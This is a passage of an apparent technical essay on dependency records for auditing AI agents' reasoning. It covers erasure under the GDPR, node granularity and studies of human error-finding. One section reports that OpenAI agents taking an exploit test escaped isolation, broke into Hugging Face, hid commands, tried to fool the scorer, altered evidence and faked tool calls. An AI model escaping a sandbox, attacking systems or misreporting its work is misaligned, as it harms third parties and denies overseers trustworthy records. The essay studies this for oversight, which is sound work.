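4. On a valid erasure request, it deletes the statement and the number and leaves the fingerprint.

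The hash chain stays intact because it was computed from the fingerprints, so an auditor can still verify that nobody removed or reordered entries. If the applicant kept both the statement and the number, the auditor can also check whether the applicant's copy matches the original.

The random number matters because many personal details are easy to guess. An 80-year span contains only about 29,000 possible dates of birth. If the company stored a plain fingerprint of the date, anyone could compute all 29,000 fingerprints and find the match almost instantly. Including a long random number makes guessing impractical once the company has deleted that number.

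Even after the company deletes the statement, the entry's time and its links to other entries may identify the applicant. The company also has to delete conclusions that contain personal data, such as "this applicant lacks the licence", and any copies held elsewhere. A dependency record helps because searching forward from the deleted statement finds the conclusions drawn from it. Whether the remaining fingerprint counts as personal data depends on whether someone could link it to the applicant. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the GDPR amendments proposed alongside the AI Omnibus were still under negotiation when the Omnibus became law.

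Once every copy of an erased statement is gone, no auditor can check whether it supported the decision, because a fingerprint can confirm that a copy is genuine but cannot reproduce the statement. The record should mark the premise as erased, not withdrawn, since an erasure request is no reason to doubt it. If a program treats erased premises as withdrawn, past decisions that relied on them will look unfounded.

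### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much work reviewers face when a record contains actions but not the links between them. The agents were taking a test that required them to exploit software flaws, and they escaped from the test's isolated environment.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the OpenAI agents' actions from 9 to 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company had retrieved only some of the agents' logs, from an outside server the agents had taken over, and had to decode hidden commands and match them with its own system logs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before OpenAI had recognised the agents as its own, says the company used language models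 to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. The company called this the full log of the attacker's actions, but the later timeline covers only the actions it could recover.

At first, neither company knew they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. A dependency record inside either company would not have contained this connection, because each company had only part of the evidence.

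OpenAI also invited outside reviewers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at the company for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. The reviewers received 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the reviewers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

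The reviewers also had to estimate how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In an earlier set of about 285 transcripts, they found the writers of only 3 of 15 sampled messages about the attack. OpenAI later found 6 of the 15, and a larger check suggested that this set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. To test the final set, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for their writers in the transcripts. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely writer for another six, and concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could make this estimate only because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same activity.

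No person could read all this in six days, so the reviewers relied on language models, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One model missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain.

### Which questions a dependency record could have answered

Hugging Face, working from commands and system logs, concluded that the agents attacked it to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Their explanation fits the facts better, because the agents had already found a way to compute the secret strings that counted as proof of success, but believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any string obtained in an unintended way.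 A dependency record would have listed the agents' stated grounds for the attack, so nobody would have had to infer them from commands.

The second question is what would have lost its support if a premise had failed. The agents' belief about the scorer came from a research paper and was apparently false. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the computed strings. A forward search from this belief would have found much of the agents' research into fooling the scorer, including the attack. Dependency records are most useful for this question, though a person still has to discover that the premise is false.

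The third question is when and why the agents changed their minds. One agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's servers also hosted the test's target programs. Other agents looked for a connection and found none, and the coordinator then seemed to lose interest. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have finished or run out of budget. A history of its beliefs could have settled this by recording whether it gave up that hope, when, and why.

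All three answers depend on the record being honest. Many of these agents tried to alter evidence of what they had done, and over 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, though only in small tests. A reviewer would have had to check any record the agents wrote against logs outside their control. Such a record also would not have helped Hugging Face during the attack, because OpenAI would have held it.

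### One node per sentence, claim or decision

Anyone who builds a dependency record has to decide how much each node contains. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) split the written reasoning of language models into sentences. Their 13 examples contained 2,030 sentences, an average of 156 each. Only 1,171 sentences, or about 90 per example, made a checkable claim. The rest included plans and remarks such as "this seems reasonable".

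Suppose the package agent's reasoning is of this average length and mostly repeats or leads up to the seven propositions used so far. The table is based on the assumptions that a reader needs ten seconds per node and that a link can run only from an earlier node to a later one.

| One node for each | Nodes | Possible links | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 156 | 12,090 | 26 minutes |
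| Sentence with a checkable claim | 90 | 4,005 | 15 minutes |
| Distinct claim | 7 | 21 | About 1 minute |
| Decision | 1 | 0 | 10 seconds |

A finer grain also makes paths longer, so extraction errors break more of them. The method Chen and colleagues used to find premises had identified 90% of them in an earlier study. At that rate, if errors were independent, a two-link path would be complete 81% of the time and a ten-link path only 35%.

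A record with too few nodes loses distinctions. For example, a single node for the decision to publish cannot show that the decision could stand without the scan but not without the key. A good rule is to give two statements separate nodes if one could fail without the other. The scan and the review therefore need separate nodes, but three sentences that restate the scan's result can share one.

Merging sentences into one node per claim can hide a change in confidence. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model recalled a baseball statistic as uncertain, then later repeated it as an established fact without new evidence. The record should keep the original doubt and link each node to the sentences behind it, so that a reviewer can see the change.

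### Reading a slice instead of the whole record

Even a record with few nodes per decision grows large over time. If the team reviews 1,000 packages a year, each with seven propositions of its own, the record gains 7,000 nodes. A reviewer interested in one package needs only a slice, which contains the decision and everything a backward search from it finds. That slice has seven nodes, however many other packages the record contains.

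The slice has to come from the record as it stood when the agent made the decision. It should also include all the alternative reasons, or the verdict will look more fragile than it is.

A mathematics student in Chen and colleagues' study used such a slice to check a 97-step calculation. When she selected the final answer, which was wrong, the program highlighted the steps it depended on. She followed them back to a subtraction where the plan was to borrow from the thousands digit, but the model had not reduced that digit.

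Another participant found a weakness outside the slice. The model had collected facts about a baseball player who might have been the right answer, then dropped him without finishing the comparison. A backward search from the final answer would have missed those facts because the answer did not depend on them. The participant noticed them because the program also ranked steps by their importance in the whole graph.

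A reviewer therefore needs a second search for evidence left out of the decision. For the package, this would cover objections to the propositions in the slice, withdrawn entries about the same release, and any scans in the outside log that the agent did not cite. Failed attempts can also matter. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face failed but that together they helped the agents find a way in. A slice of the actions that led directly to the break-in would omit many of these failures, while a slice of the agents' reasons would include any failure that led an agent to choose its next route.

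### Whether people find more errors with a graph

There is little evidence on human readers. The study with the clearest comparison is *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which analysed results from 125 undergraduates who checked solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions, nine with a planted error and one correct, in one of four randomly assigned formats. The students had to judge whether each solution was correct and identify the faulty step in any they thought was wrong.

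| Format | Correct judgements | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Participants were significantly more accurate with all three interactive formats than with plain text, on both measures of accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the interactive formats, and time did not differ significantly between any two formats. The study therefore doesn't show that a graph is better than well-presented text. The interactive formats also included a summary of the problem and colour-coded quantities, which may account for much of the gain.

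The first column is hard to interpret because nine out of ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected everything without reading would have scored 90%, more than any of the groups. The second column is better evidence, since finding the faulty step requires some understanding of the solution. Zhou and colleagues also report the same overall test result for judgements, faulty steps and time, which suggests a copying error, although the comparisons between pairs of formats differ.

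Chen and colleagues tested longer reasoning, but with only 16 participants and no group that read plain text. In sessions of about 50 minutes, each participant examined two examples with a program that displayed the links between steps and flagged possible errors. Participants gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate errors and 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. These ratings show that they liked the program, but not that it helped them find more errors. One participant said it was impossible to tell which steps the lines connected once many of them crossed. In a separate test, the program found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong.

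Both studies tested whether people could find mistakes in a finished piece of reasoning, but not whether they could tell what would lose support if a premise failed, or when and why a system had changed its position. Researchers could test whether dependency records help with these questions by giving some reviewers the package record and others an ordinary log of the same events, then comparing their answers and times. Some of the graphs should have a missing link, because reviewers who trust a clear diagram may be less likely to look for what it leaves out.
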